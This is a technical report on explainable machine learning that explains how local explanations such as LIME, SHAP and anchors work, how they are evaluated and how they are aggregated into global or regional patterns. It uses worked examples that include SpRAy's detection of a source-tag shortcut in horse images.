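# Finding Global Patterns in Collections of Local Explanations, and Applying an Explanation to New Inputs

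## Local explanations and the two questions asked of them

In machine learning, a local explanation is a simple description of how a model behaves at and near one input. If a model turns down a loan application, for example, a local explanation can show the applicant which facts in the application led to the decision, in a short form such as a list of weighted features or an if-then rule. Researchers turned to local explanations because the models that predict best, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, are usually too complicated to describe as a whole in a way people can follow.

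The standard methods are LIME (2016), SHAP (2017) and anchors (2018). In *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018) introduced another, MAPLE, which builds on random forests. They also pointed out that local explanations in general can miss patterns in the model's overall behaviour, and that it is hard to tell whether an explanation for one input also holds for another.

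### Local, global and example-based explanations

A model $f$ takes an input $x$ (a list of feature values) and returns an output $f(x)$, such as an interest rate or the probability of a default. A local explanation at $x$ is a simple function $g_x$ that should satisfy $g_x(x') \approx f(x')$ whenever $x'$ is close to $x$. Plumb and colleagues call a function simple if a person can carry out the whole calculation in reasonable time and can say what each step means. Linear models with few terms, small decision trees and short rule lists meet this definition. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) gives the example of an applicant to whom a model assigns an interest rate of 8%. In its two-term explanation, a low ratio of debt to income takes 3 points off the rate, and a short credit history adds 11.

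A global explanation describes the model over all the inputs of interest, or over a stated large part of them. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) defines local and global explanations in the same way, except for the region $A$ that they cover. An explanation on $A$ is a low-complexity model whose error on $A$ is within a small tolerance of the best that its class of models can achieve. The explanation is local if $A$ is a ball of some radius around one input, and global if $A$ is the part of the input space where people intend to use $f$.

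Example-based explanations consist of training examples rather than features. They identify the examples that most resemble the input or most influenced the prediction, usually by giving each training example a weight.

### How LIME, SHAP and anchors work

**LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a small linear model to the behaviour of $f$ around $x$. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first rewrite the input as a list of parts that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image. LIME then makes thousands of altered copies by deleting random parts, runs $f$ on every copy, and weights each copy $z$ by its closeness to the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off. The linear model $g$ is the one that minimises

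$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

with $z'$ standing for the present-or-absent version of $z$. To keep the result readable, LIME first selects $K$ parts with the lasso, a regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then fits the weights of those $K$ by least squares. In one of the paper's cases a classifier told posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of a single prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The word "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

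**SHAP** (SHapley Additive exPlanations) gives each feature a score for its part in one prediction, which makes it an attribution method. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, take the scores from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Start from the base value, the average prediction when nobody knows anything about the input. Then reveal the features of $x$ one at a time. The expected prediction moves step by step from the base value to $f(x)$, and each feature gets the credit for the step taken at its turn. Where features interact, the credit depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders. With $F$ for the set of features and $v(S)$ for the expected prediction once the features in $S$ are known, the score of feature $i$ is

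$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. Suppose a model outputs 1 for applicants who have both a job and a clean record and 0 for everyone else. Half of all applicants have a job and, independently, half have a clean record, so the base value is 1/4. For an applicant with both, revealing the job first raises the expectation by 1/4, to 1/2, and revealing the record then raises it by 1/2, to 1. In the other order, the record adds 1/4 and the job adds 1/2. Each feature's score is the average of its two contributions, 3/8, and the scores plus the base value add up to the prediction, 1.

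Lundberg and Lee call this adding-up property local accuracy. They prove that only one additive scoring satisfies it and two other properties: a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of the other features. The expectation $v(S)$ is hard to compute exactly, so a common shortcut is to fill in the unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones.

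For a linear model with weights $w_i$ and independent features, the SHAP score of feature $i$ is $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$. An applicant with average income therefore gets a score of zero for income, however heavily the model weighs it, while an applicant with twice that income may get a large score. It is easy to misread a SHAP score as a slope, but the slope here is $w_i$ for both applicants.

**Anchors** are rules. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for a set of conditions $A$, all true of $x$, that nearly fixes the model's output whatever the other features do. For one prediction about income the rule was that a person who has never married and has no capital gain or loss earns at most 50,000 dollars. Let $D$ be a distribution of altered copies of $x$, and $D(\cdot|A)$ the same distribution restricted to copies that satisfy the rule. Two numbers describe the rule:

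$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = P_{z \sim D(\cdot|A)}\bigl[f(z) = f(x)\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{cov}(A) = P_{z \sim D}\bigl[z \text{ satisfies } A\bigr].$$

Precision is how often the model gives the same output where the rule applies, and coverage is how often the rule applies. A rule counts as an anchor if its precision reaches a set level, 0.95 in the paper, and the search selects the anchor with the largest coverage. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten best candidates in each round and drawing more copies only when needed to tell candidates apart. Because precision is estimated from samples, an anchor is guaranteed to reach the set level only with high probability.

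Requiring high precision can greatly reduce a rule's coverage. For a person close to the model's decision boundary, the search returned a rule with conditions on nine of the twelve recorded features, so it applies to hardly anyone else.

Authors disagree about whether anchors are local or global explanations. The MAPLE paper classifies them as global because they are rules that specify which inputs they apply to. Their inventors call them local because each one starts from a single prediction. The inventors' usage fits the definitions above better, since one anchor describes one limited set of inputs.

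### What a collection shows, and where one explanation holds

The first question is what a collection of local explanations shows about the whole model. Finding "Posting" in the explanation for one post gives reason to suspect that the classifier relies on message headers, and finding it in hundreds of explanations would be good evidence that it does. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) argues that combining many local explanations of a tree-based model can represent its global structure while staying faithful to the model at each input. However, Ribeiro and colleagues warn in the LIME paper that features that matter globally may not matter in a given local context, and vice versa. How much a collection reveals thus depends on which explanations it includes and how one combines them.

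The literature uses "global pattern" in two senses. In the broad sense, which this report uses, it means any regularity in the model's behaviour that shows across many inputs. Plumb and colleagues use it more narrowly, for effects that are discontinuous, or very strong within a small region, and therefore hard for local explanations to capture. "Threshold effect" is a clearer name for these.

A lender's model might refuse everyone whose debts exceed 30% of income and treat all other applicants alike. Its output would then be constant on each side of that threshold. A linear explanation fitted on one side gives the debt ratio a weight of zero, even though the output depends only on that ratio. An explanation fitted across the threshold gives a gentle slope that the model does not have. Collecting more explanations of the first kind would not help, because their average weight would still be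 zero. SHAP scores would reflect the ratio's effect, because they compare the applicant with the average input rather than with close neighbours, but they would not show where the threshold is.

The second question is when a single explanation, made for one input, also holds for a new input. In *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) call the original input the source point and the new input the target point.

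An example in the anchors paper shows how applying a local explanation to a new input can mislead. LIME's explanation of a sentiment classifier's positive prediction for "This movie is not bad" gives the word "not" a positive weight. A reader who applied that weight to a sentence containing "not good" would get the sign wrong. The explanation was accurate where LIME fitted it, but it doesn't indicate where it stops being accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues call this problem unclear coverage.

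An experiment also measured this with simulated users, who had to predict the outputs of three types of model on test cases from three tabular datasets. A user who applied every LIME explanation to every test case was right between 66% and 81% of the time, depending on the dataset and the model. A user who followed anchors was right 93% to nearly 100% of the time. This comparison favours anchors, because the second user made no prediction where the rule did not apply, and the average rule applied to between 1% and 29% of the test cases. When the LIME user could also abstain, using a cut-off tuned on the test data to match the anchors' precision, neither method had a clear lead in coverage. Real users could not tune such a cut-off, so anchors mainly help by showing them when to abstain.

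### Testing an explanation away from its source

The obvious check on an explanation is to compare $g_x(x)$ with $f(x)$, that is, to see whether it reproduces the prediction it explains. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, call this point fidelity. It has a serious flaw, which the MAPLE paper exposes with a constant explanation:

$$g_x(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x'.$$

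An explanation that gives every feature a weight of zero and puts the whole prediction into the constant term matches the model perfectly at the source. But it would tell the loan applicant only that the rate is 8%, not how any feature affected it. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with an explanation that simply returns the prediction. Someone who already knows the prediction can't use this explanation to rule out any more candidates for what the model might be.

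The remedy is to test the explanation at other inputs. Let $N_x$ be a neighbourhood of $x$, meaning a distribution of points around it. Neighbourhood fidelity is the expected squared error of the explanation over that distribution:

$$\mathrm{NF}(f, g_x, N_x) = E_{x' \sim N_x}\Bigl[\bigl(g_x(x') - f(x')\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Despite its name, this measure is an error, so lower is better. Averaging it over many source points scores an explanation method as a whole. (Li and colleagues also study a mirrored version, which first draws the target from the data and then draws a source near it.) The MAPLE paper calls essentially the same quantity the causal local explanation metric. Here "causal" refers only to how the input affects the model's output, not to causes in the outside world. A good explanation predicts how the output will change when someone changes the input.

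A small calculation shows how the test detects the constant explanation. Let $f(x) = 10x$ for a single feature, and let $N_x$ be a normal distribution around $x$ with standard deviation 0.1. The explanation $g_x(x') = 10x'$ has zero error everywhere. The constant explanation has an expected squared error of $100 \times 0.1^2 = 1$, although the two explanations agree at $x$ itself.

An explanation can do well across the neighbourhood and still be wrong at its centre. Koriche and colleagues found that LIME systematically fails to reproduce $f(x)$ at the input it explains, and that MAPLE frequently fails too. LIME sometimes had a lower error over the neighbourhood than their own methods, which force an exact match at $x$. They attributed this to LIME not having to match $f(x)$ exactly. That trade-off may not suit an applicant who asked about one decision.

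Some of the remaining error comes from fitting a straight line. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) used regression splines, which can curve, and sampled directly from the neighbourhood they wanted instead of reweighting. Their root mean square error was 32% lower on average than that of the local methods they compared against. A curved function is presumably harder to read than a list of weights.

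The choice of neighbourhood matters at least as much. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) reports that LIME's fit was significantly worse within a small radius of the explained point than within a wide one, because features with global influence had shaped the supposedly local model. The distribution of the data also matters, and *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) argues that faithfulness may need to be measured again in every setting where people use an explanation system.

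The width of $N_x$ can even change which of two methods has the lower error. In the MAPLE paper, Plumb and colleagues used LIME and MAPLE to explain a support vector model on eight datasets, with all features scaled to a variance of one. When the neighbourhood had a standard deviation of 0.1, MAPLE had the lower error on seven of the eight datasets. At 0.25, MAPLE was significantly better on four, and LIME was significantly better on the three with the most features. Plumb and colleagues consider 0.25 too wide to count as local when there are many features. That view is reasonable, but it depends on which inputs an explanation should cover, and whoever picks $N_x$ has to judge that because the formula does not specify it.

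## Averaging feature scores over a dataset

The most common way to combine local explanations is to give each feature a single number for the whole dataset. An analyst computes an attribution for every input, drops the signs of the scores, and averages each feature's scores over all the inputs. If $\phi_j(x_i)$ is the SHAP score of feature $j$ at input $x_i$, and there are $n$ inputs, the mean absolute SHAP of the feature is

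$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\phi_j(x_i)|.$$

Dropping the signs stops opposite effects from cancelling. If income adds 2 points to one applicant's interest rate and takes 2 points off another's, the signed average is 0 and the mean absolute value is 2. Sorting the features by $I_j$ gives a ranking that people usually read as the features' importance to the model.

The SHAP software produces this ranking by default. For *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten developers experienced with interpretability tools, and all ten used the ranking somewhere in their work. It is also popular in the sciences. For example, one study of wastewater treatment used it to pick 4 of 32 features to examine more closely. The main alternative is to rank features by the mean of their squared scores, which gives more weight to large effects.

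Analysts compute both averages from a sample, but for years they had no way to put confidence intervals on them. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) give a method in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, but their intervals concern how the features relate to the real outcome, not how a particular model uses them.

### What the average leaves out

A feature can have a high average score because it matters a lot for a few inputs or moderately for many. Okeson and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict whether a person earns at least 50,000 dollars a year. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute SHAP value, at 0.73, while weekly working hours scored 0.43. But capital gain had one of the three largest scores for 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours. Capital loss ranked eighth by the mean but second by the range of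 its scores (the largest minus the smallest), because a few people had extreme losses.

Okeson and colleagues then showed seven of the developers four such rankings side by side. As intended, the developers became less sure what the model had learned, but they worried about how long the comparison would take. *Explainable AI for Trees* recommends a plot with one dot per input, which shows the whole distribution of scores and works well for a dozen features but badly for a thousand.

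The average also loses the direction of an effect. Take the model $f = x_1 x_2$, where each input is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, independently of the other. The base value is 0. Revealing $x_1$ first leaves the expected prediction at 0, because $x_2$ could still go either way, and revealing $x_2$ then moves it to $x_1x_2$. In the other order $x_1$ gets all the credit. Its SHAP score is the average of the two:

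$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(0 + x_1x_2\bigr) = \frac{x_1x_2}{2}.$$

Over the four possible inputs, the score is $+0.5$ twice and $-0.5$ twice. The signed average is 0, which wrongly suggests that $x_1$ has no effect. The mean absolute value is 0.5, which shows that $x_1$ matters but not that its effect reverses. Raising $x_1$ from $-1$ to $+1$ raises the output by 2 when $x_2 = 1$ and lowers it by 2 when $x_2 = -1$. The model $h = (x_1+x_2)/2$ has the same signed average and mean absolute SHAP for each feature, so these averages can't be used to tell the two models apart, even though raising $x_1$ always raises the output of $h$.

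SHAP interaction values would separate them. They split each score into the feature's own effect and its joint effects with other features, and for $x_1x_2$ the whole score is joint. *Explainable AI for Trees* gives a fast, exact way to compute them for tree-based models. Methods that work for any model can be too slow. On one dataset of kidney patients, the paper estimates that sampling methods would need almost two days of processor time for ordinary SHAP scores and over three years for interaction values. Another remedy is to split the inputs into regions, here $x_2 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, and look at how the score changes with the feature's value in each. For $x_1x_2$, the score of $x_1$ rises with $x_1$ in the first region and falls in the second, whereas for $h$ it rises in both.

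### Adding up LIME weights

In text, most words occur in only a few documents, so it matters a great deal whether one adds up a word's scores or averages them. The LIME paper adds them up. If $W_{ij}$ is the weight of word $j$ in the explanation of document $i$, the word's importance is

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} |W_{ij}|}.$$

This score sums a word's weights across documents and then takes the square root. The root has no effect on the ranking, because a larger sum always has a larger root. It only makes a difference when importance scores are added together, as in the "submodular pick" that Ribeiro and colleagues use to choose a few explanations to show a user. The ranking depends on the sum, which favours common words. A word with a weight of 0.01 in each of 10,000 documents has a total of 100 and outranks a word with a weight of 0.5 in each of 100 documents, whose total is 50.

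*Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) compares this formula with two alternatives. The first, average importance, divides the sum of a word's absolute weights by the number of documents where its weight is nonzero. This removes the advantage of common words, but it assumes that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs.

The other alternative, homogeneity-weighted importance, favours words whose influence is concentrated in one class. It computes LIME's importance separately for the documents of each class $c$, and turns the results into shares $p_{cj}$ that add up to 1 for each word. The entropy of these shares, $H_j = -\sum_c p_{cj}\log p_{cj}$, is 0 if all of a word's importance lies in one class and grows as it spreads over more of them. The final score is

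$$I^{H}_j = \left(1 - \frac{H_j - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}\right) I_j,$$

where $H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest entropies of any word. A word found only in posts about hockey keeps its full score, and "the" loses most of its own.

To test a ranking, van der Linden and colleagues deleted words from each document, starting with the one that ranked highest globally, and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. A good ranking should produce a large drop early. They ran the test on two neural networks. One classified sentences from reviews as positive or negative with 85% accuracy, and the other sorted newsgroup posts into 20 subjects with about 75% accuracy.

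LIME's formula did only slightly better than deleting words at random, and for the first few words deleted it did no better than random. Both alternatives clearly beat LIME's formula. Average importance was slightly ahead on the reviews, while homogeneity-weighted importance was ahead on the newsgroups by a wider margin.

Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that the number of classes explains this. With two classes, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so each explanation covers both. With twenty, an explanation covers only the predicted class. A hockey word in a post about medicine gets a low weight, which lowers the word's average even though the word matters greatly for hockey posts. Their suggestion is plausible, but the two tasks also differed in the type of network and the length of the documents, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of classes.

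### Aggregating anchors over text

Anchors have no weights to average, but one can count them. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) studies one-word anchors. A word is an anchor in a document if the prediction nearly always stays the same when the word remains in place and a language model replaces random other words. For each word $w$ and each class, let $A^+(w)$ be the number of occurrences in which the word is an anchor, and $A^-(w)$ the number in which it isn't.

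The formulas for LIME can also be used with anchors, but they have the same weaknesses. Mor and colleagues applied them to a classifier that separates spam from genuine reviews of toys. Ranking by $\sqrt{A^+}$ put "it", "the" and "to" among the top ten words for genuine reviews, because the anchor search sometimes picks a word by mistake, and this happens many times for very common words. Ranking by the share of occurrences that are anchors, $A^+/(A^+ + A^-)$, gave high places to "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths", because a word that occurs only once gets the highest possible share if it is an anchor that time.

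Their own score allows for false anchors. It assumes that a fraction $\alpha$ of anchor positions hold words that really drive the prediction, and that the rest hold words drawn from the same distribution as the non-anchors. If $a(w)$ is the word's share of all anchors in the class and $b(w)$ its share of all non-anchors, the estimate is

$$q(w) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,a(w) - \left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\right) b(w).$$

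They set $\alpha = 0.5$, which makes the score $2a(w) - b(w)$. Suppose "the" makes up 3% of anchors and 5% of non-anchors, while "broke" makes up 2% of anchors and 0.1% of non-anchors. Then "the" scores 0.010 and "broke" scores 0.039, although "the" is an anchor more often. On the toy reviews, "waste" and "price" rose in the new ranking, though "not", "but" and "it" stayed in the top ten.

In their deletion tests, the new score did best at the start, $\sqrt{A^+}$ did about as well overall, and the share of occurrences did worst. This seems to contradict the 2019 comparison, where averaging beat LIME's root of a sum, but the tests differed. Van der Linden and colleagues deleted each document's own highest-ranked words. Mor and colleagues deleted only the top 20 words for the class and left documents without any of them unchanged, so a list of rare words was unlikely to score well. Mor and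 colleagues' test is more relevant to someone who wants a short list of words to read.

A further experiment gives more direct evidence that the listed words affect the classifier. "Crisis" was a top word for negative tweets about the coronavirus. Adding the sentence "People shouldn't fret over this crisis" to tweets of the opposite class cut the classifier's accuracy by 62%. The drop was only 2% when the added sentence used "situation" instead of "crisis".

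The main obstacle is cost, because the anchor search has to run the classifier on many altered copies of a document for every word in it. With the published anchor code, 10,000 documents took almost two days, and better programming still left more than an hour. Mor and colleagues made the computation up to 30 times faster with several shortcuts:

- They accepted less certainty about each anchor, which requires fewer altered copies.
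- They considered 50 replacements for each masked word instead of 500.
- They skipped any word that could no longer reach the top of the list even if all its remaining occurrences were anchors. This alone saved 30% to 40% of the running time.
- They left out stop words and words that occurred fewer than five times.

The faster versions generally found about 80% of the same top words and lost a little quality on most tasks. Individual explanations can apparently be quite rough when the aim is to rank words over thousands of documents, presumably because many of their errors cancel out.

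### When a small average justifies discarding a feature

People also use these averages to drop features, usually by setting a threshold for mean absolute SHAP. *MinShap* (2026) points out that such methods generally lack statistical guarantees. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a small average doesn't mean that the model hardly depends on the feature, even if the feature's score is exactly zero at every input in the data.

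This happens because most SHAP software uses a shortcut that fills in unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones. The resulting combinations may never occur in reality, but the software still uses the model's outputs for them to compute the scores of real inputs.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two features whose values lie on a ring in the plane. Because SHAP scores are linear in the model's outputs, they could use a linear program to search for a counterexample. The program constrained the first feature's score to zero everywhere on the ring and maximised the difference in output between two points that differed only in that feature. The resulting function clearly varies with the first feature on the ring, but its values off the ring are chosen so that the feature's scores cancel to zero.

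A smaller example makes the cancellation easy to check. Let $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1(1-4x_2)$, and let the data contain only the first three combinations in this table.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Share of the data | Share after shuffling | Output | SHAP score of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
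| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/8 | −3 | −2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 3 | 2 |

On the data the output always equals $x_1$, yet the SHAP score of $x_1$ is always zero. For the input $(1, 0)$, SHAP starts from the base value of 0. If $x_1$ is added first, SHAP averages the outputs at $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which are 1 and −3, so the expected prediction falls from 0 to −1. If $x_1$ is added second, the prediction rises from 0 to 1. These changes cancel, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. An analyst who dropped $x_1$ because of its zero scores could no longer tell the first two rows apart.

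The remedy is to look at the scores on what Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the extended support, which contains every combination of the features' individual values, whether or not those values occur together. The extended distribution $\mu^*$ is the product of the features' separate (marginal) distributions. In the example, the extended support includes all six rows, and the mean absolute SHAP of $x_1$ over $\mu^*$ is $\tfrac18\cdot 2 + \tfrac18\cdot 2 = 0.5$.

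They prove that a feature's score is zero on the whole extended support if and only if the model $f$ doesn't depend on the feature anywhere there. They write the score as $A - B$, where $A$ averages the expected predictions with the feature known and $B$ averages those with it unknown. $B$ cannot vary with the feature, so if the score is zero everywhere, $A$ equals $B$ and cannot vary with it either. The difficult step is showing that $f$ can be recovered from $A$ without reintroducing a dependence on the feature. The argument fails on the original data because $A$ also depends on the model's outputs at points where nobody has checked the score.

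In practice scores are rarely exactly zero, so a second theorem covers small ones. Suppose the model has $d$ features and outputs between 0 and 1, and the mean absolute SHAP of feature $i$, computed and averaged over $\mu^*$, is at most $\varepsilon$. Then some function $g$ that ignores feature $i$ satisfies

$$E_{x \sim \mu^*}\bigl[(f(x)-g(x))^2\bigr] < d^2\varepsilon.$$

The factor $d^2$ makes this bound loose. Always predicting 0.5 gives a squared error of at most 0.25, so with 32 features the theorem is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00024. The error is also an average over $\mu^*$. When features are strongly correlated, realistic inputs can make up a small part of that distribution, and the error on them could be much larger than the average.

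The remedy is easy to apply. One shuffles each column of the data table independently, computes SHAP scores on the shuffled table, and averages their absolute values. The guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular way of approximating SHAP scores, with an added term for sampling error. It holds regardless of how accurately KernelSHAP approximates the true scores.

However, shuffling makes the average depend even more on inputs that cannot occur. A shuffled table of loan applicants might include 20-year-olds with 30 years of work experience. The model never saw such people in training, and its outputs for them may be arbitrary. If we replace the model in the table with $f = -3x_1x_2$, the output is 0 on all the real data. The mean absolute SHAP of $x_1$ is 0.375 on the real data and 0.75 after shuffling, although dropping $x_1$ would not change the output for any real input. So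 a small average over shuffled data is a reason to discard a feature, but a large one is weak evidence that the feature matters in practice.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that there are better methods than theirs for selecting features. One established alternative, Leave-One-Covariate-Out, compares the prediction error with and without a feature. It needs no impossible inputs, but it requires fitting a new model for every feature tested.

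## Grouping similar explanations into clusters and regions

An average over a whole dataset can hide groups of inputs that the model treats differently, so analysts also group the inputs and describe each group separately. Some methods group inputs that have similar explanations, regardless of where they lie in the input space. Others try to divide that space into regions within which the explanations are similar.

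The best-known method for clustering explanations is Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), developed mainly for image classifiers by Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching its trainer's reactions. The name now stands for models that get the right answer for a bad reason.

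### How SpRAy clusters relevance maps

SpRAy works on relevance maps, which are attributions that give each pixel of an image a score. Lapuschkin and colleagues compute them with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the model's output $f(x)$ for one class and passes it backwards through the layers. Each neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$, so that neuron $i$ receives

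$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

When the relevance reaches the pixels, their scores add up to $f(x)$.

Photographs differ in size and shape, so SpRAy next shrinks every map to the same grid of 20 by 20 cells, adding up the relevance that falls in each cell. Lapuschkin and colleagues got similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50. SpRAy then links each map to the $k$ maps most similar to it, with $k$ equal to the logarithm of the number of maps. Let $W$ be a matrix with a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 for every other pair, and let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with each map's number of links. The graph Laplacian is

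$$L = D - W.$$

The number of zero eigenvalues of $L$ equals the number of groups that have no links between them. Groups in real data usually have a few links between them, so the analyst looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump, called an eigengap.

For example, take four maps that form two linked pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. A weak link of weight 0.1 between one map in each pair changes them to 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. The gap after the second eigenvalue still points to two clusters. (SpRAy uses a rescaled version of $L$, which allows comparisons between classes with different numbers of images.)

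A standard algorithm such as k-means then uses the eigenvectors of $L$ to assign the maps to clusters. Finally, a person must look at a few maps from each cluster and decide whether the model's predictions there have a sound basis.

### The source tag in the horse pictures

Lapuschkin and colleagues tried SpRAy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. They compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small patches of the image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two models did about equally well on horses, with an average precision of 82% for the network and 80% for the Fisher vector classifier. But about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag near the bottom edge, because they came from the same online collection.

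For the Fisher vector classifier, the eigenvalues of the horse maps had clear gaps after the third and the fourth. Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four strategies in the clusters:

- The classifier recognised a horse and rider.
- It relied on hurdles and other surroundings of a riding event.
- It relied on the source tag in upright pictures.
- It relied on the source tag in wide pictures.

The neural network's maps formed a single cluster. Clustering the photographs themselves didn't expose the tag either, because the tag covers few pixels and the photographs grouped by composition and colour.

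To confirm that the tag mattered, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. They also added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, and the classifier detected a horse. These edits are much stronger evidence than the clusters because they changed only the tag.

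Researchers had already noticed the tag while looking through individual maps. SpRAy was more useful in revealing a flaw in the neural network that they had missed, even after inspecting maps from all 20 classes. The network needs square inputs, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. For aeroplanes this often produced plain blue bands, and SpRAy found a cluster of aeroplane maps with high relevance at the top and bottom edges. Padding with random noise instead lowered the aeroplane score more than any other method they tried, and much more than padding with sky blue did.

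### How well SpRAy holds up

SpRAy is still in use, partly because there are few alternatives. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, know of no broadly suitable one except labelling images by hand. They wanted to correct models that rely on misleading features, and most correction methods require labels showing which training images contain the feature. SpRAy can supply these labels if its clusters are accurate enough.

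In an easy test case, Delzer and Bender took images of handwritten digits and coloured half of the zeros red. The relevance maps for the zeros fell into two distinct clusters, one where the model used the colour and one where it used the shape. Their main experiments were harder, with little training data and very few images that did not fit the misleading pattern. They conclude that SpRAy has difficulty with complex features and severe imbalance between groups.

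Small groups may get lost partly because of how the nearest-neighbour graph is built. With 1,000 maps, the logarithm rule links each map to about 7 others. If a group has only 5 members, each has at most 4 neighbours inside the group, so at least 3 of its links must lead outside. The group can't form a separate cluster, however similar its maps are. This is a serious limitation because correction methods most need to find the rare images that break a misleading pattern.

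### Splitting the data where an effect changes

Regional methods start from the inputs instead. *From Global to Regional Explanations* (2026), a summary from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), illustrates one such method, GADGET, with a model that predicts bicycle hire. Averaged over all days, the effect of the hour rises around midday. This average curve describes neither working days nor other days well, because demand peaks at about 8 am and 6 pm on working days and around midday on other days.

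GADGET computes how the model's prediction for each record would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same. It tries simple ways of splitting the data and keeps the split that leaves these effects most similar within each part. It then repeats the search within each part until further splits stop helping. In the bicycle data, the first split separated working days from non-working days, and the second split the working days by temperature. An optional permutation test first identifies the features whose effects really depend on other features, so that GADGET can concentrate on those.

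Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CohEx*, give an explicit formula for disagreement. They call their groups cohorts. If $X_1, \dots, X_k$ are the cohorts, $n$ is the total number of inputs, $\omega(X_j, x)$ is the explanation of input $x$ computed with data from its own cohort, and $e_j$ is the average explanation in cohort $j$, the spread is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{x \in X_j} \bigl\lVert \omega(X_j, x) - e_j \bigr\rVert^2.$$

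As an example of choosing a split with this formula, suppose each day's explanation is a single number, the change in predicted hires when the hour moves from noon to 8 am. The change is +20 on cold working days, +30 on warm working days, −20 on cold days off and −30 on warm days off, and all four kinds of day are equally common.

| Split | Average effect in each group | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 650 |
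| Cold or warm | 0 and 0 | 650 |
| Working day or day off | +25 and −25 | 25 |

Splitting by temperature alone does not reduce the spread, because each half still mixes opposite effects. Splitting by type of day removes almost all of the spread, and a further split by temperature would remove the rest.

CohEx picks several inputs as centres and assigns every other input to the nearest one, rather than searching through yes-or-no splits like these. It then adds or removes centres to reduce the spread, with a penalty for exceeding the number of cohorts the user wanted. After each round, it recomputes the explanations using only the data in each cohort, because methods like SHAP and LIME would otherwise use data from outside it. For example, SHAP may give "working day" a large score when it compares a working day with all days, but the score is zero when it compares that day only with other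 working days.

In an artificial medical example, LIME rated age above family history for almost every patient. Meng and colleagues compared six methods, and only CohEx found a region where family history mattered more. On the bicycle data, with SHAP scores, CohEx had a spread of 0.32, compared with 0.48 for the same approach without recomputing, 0.66 for clustering the scores alone, and 1.16 for a tree-based method called REPID. The comparison somewhat favours CohEx because it is designed to minimise this spread.

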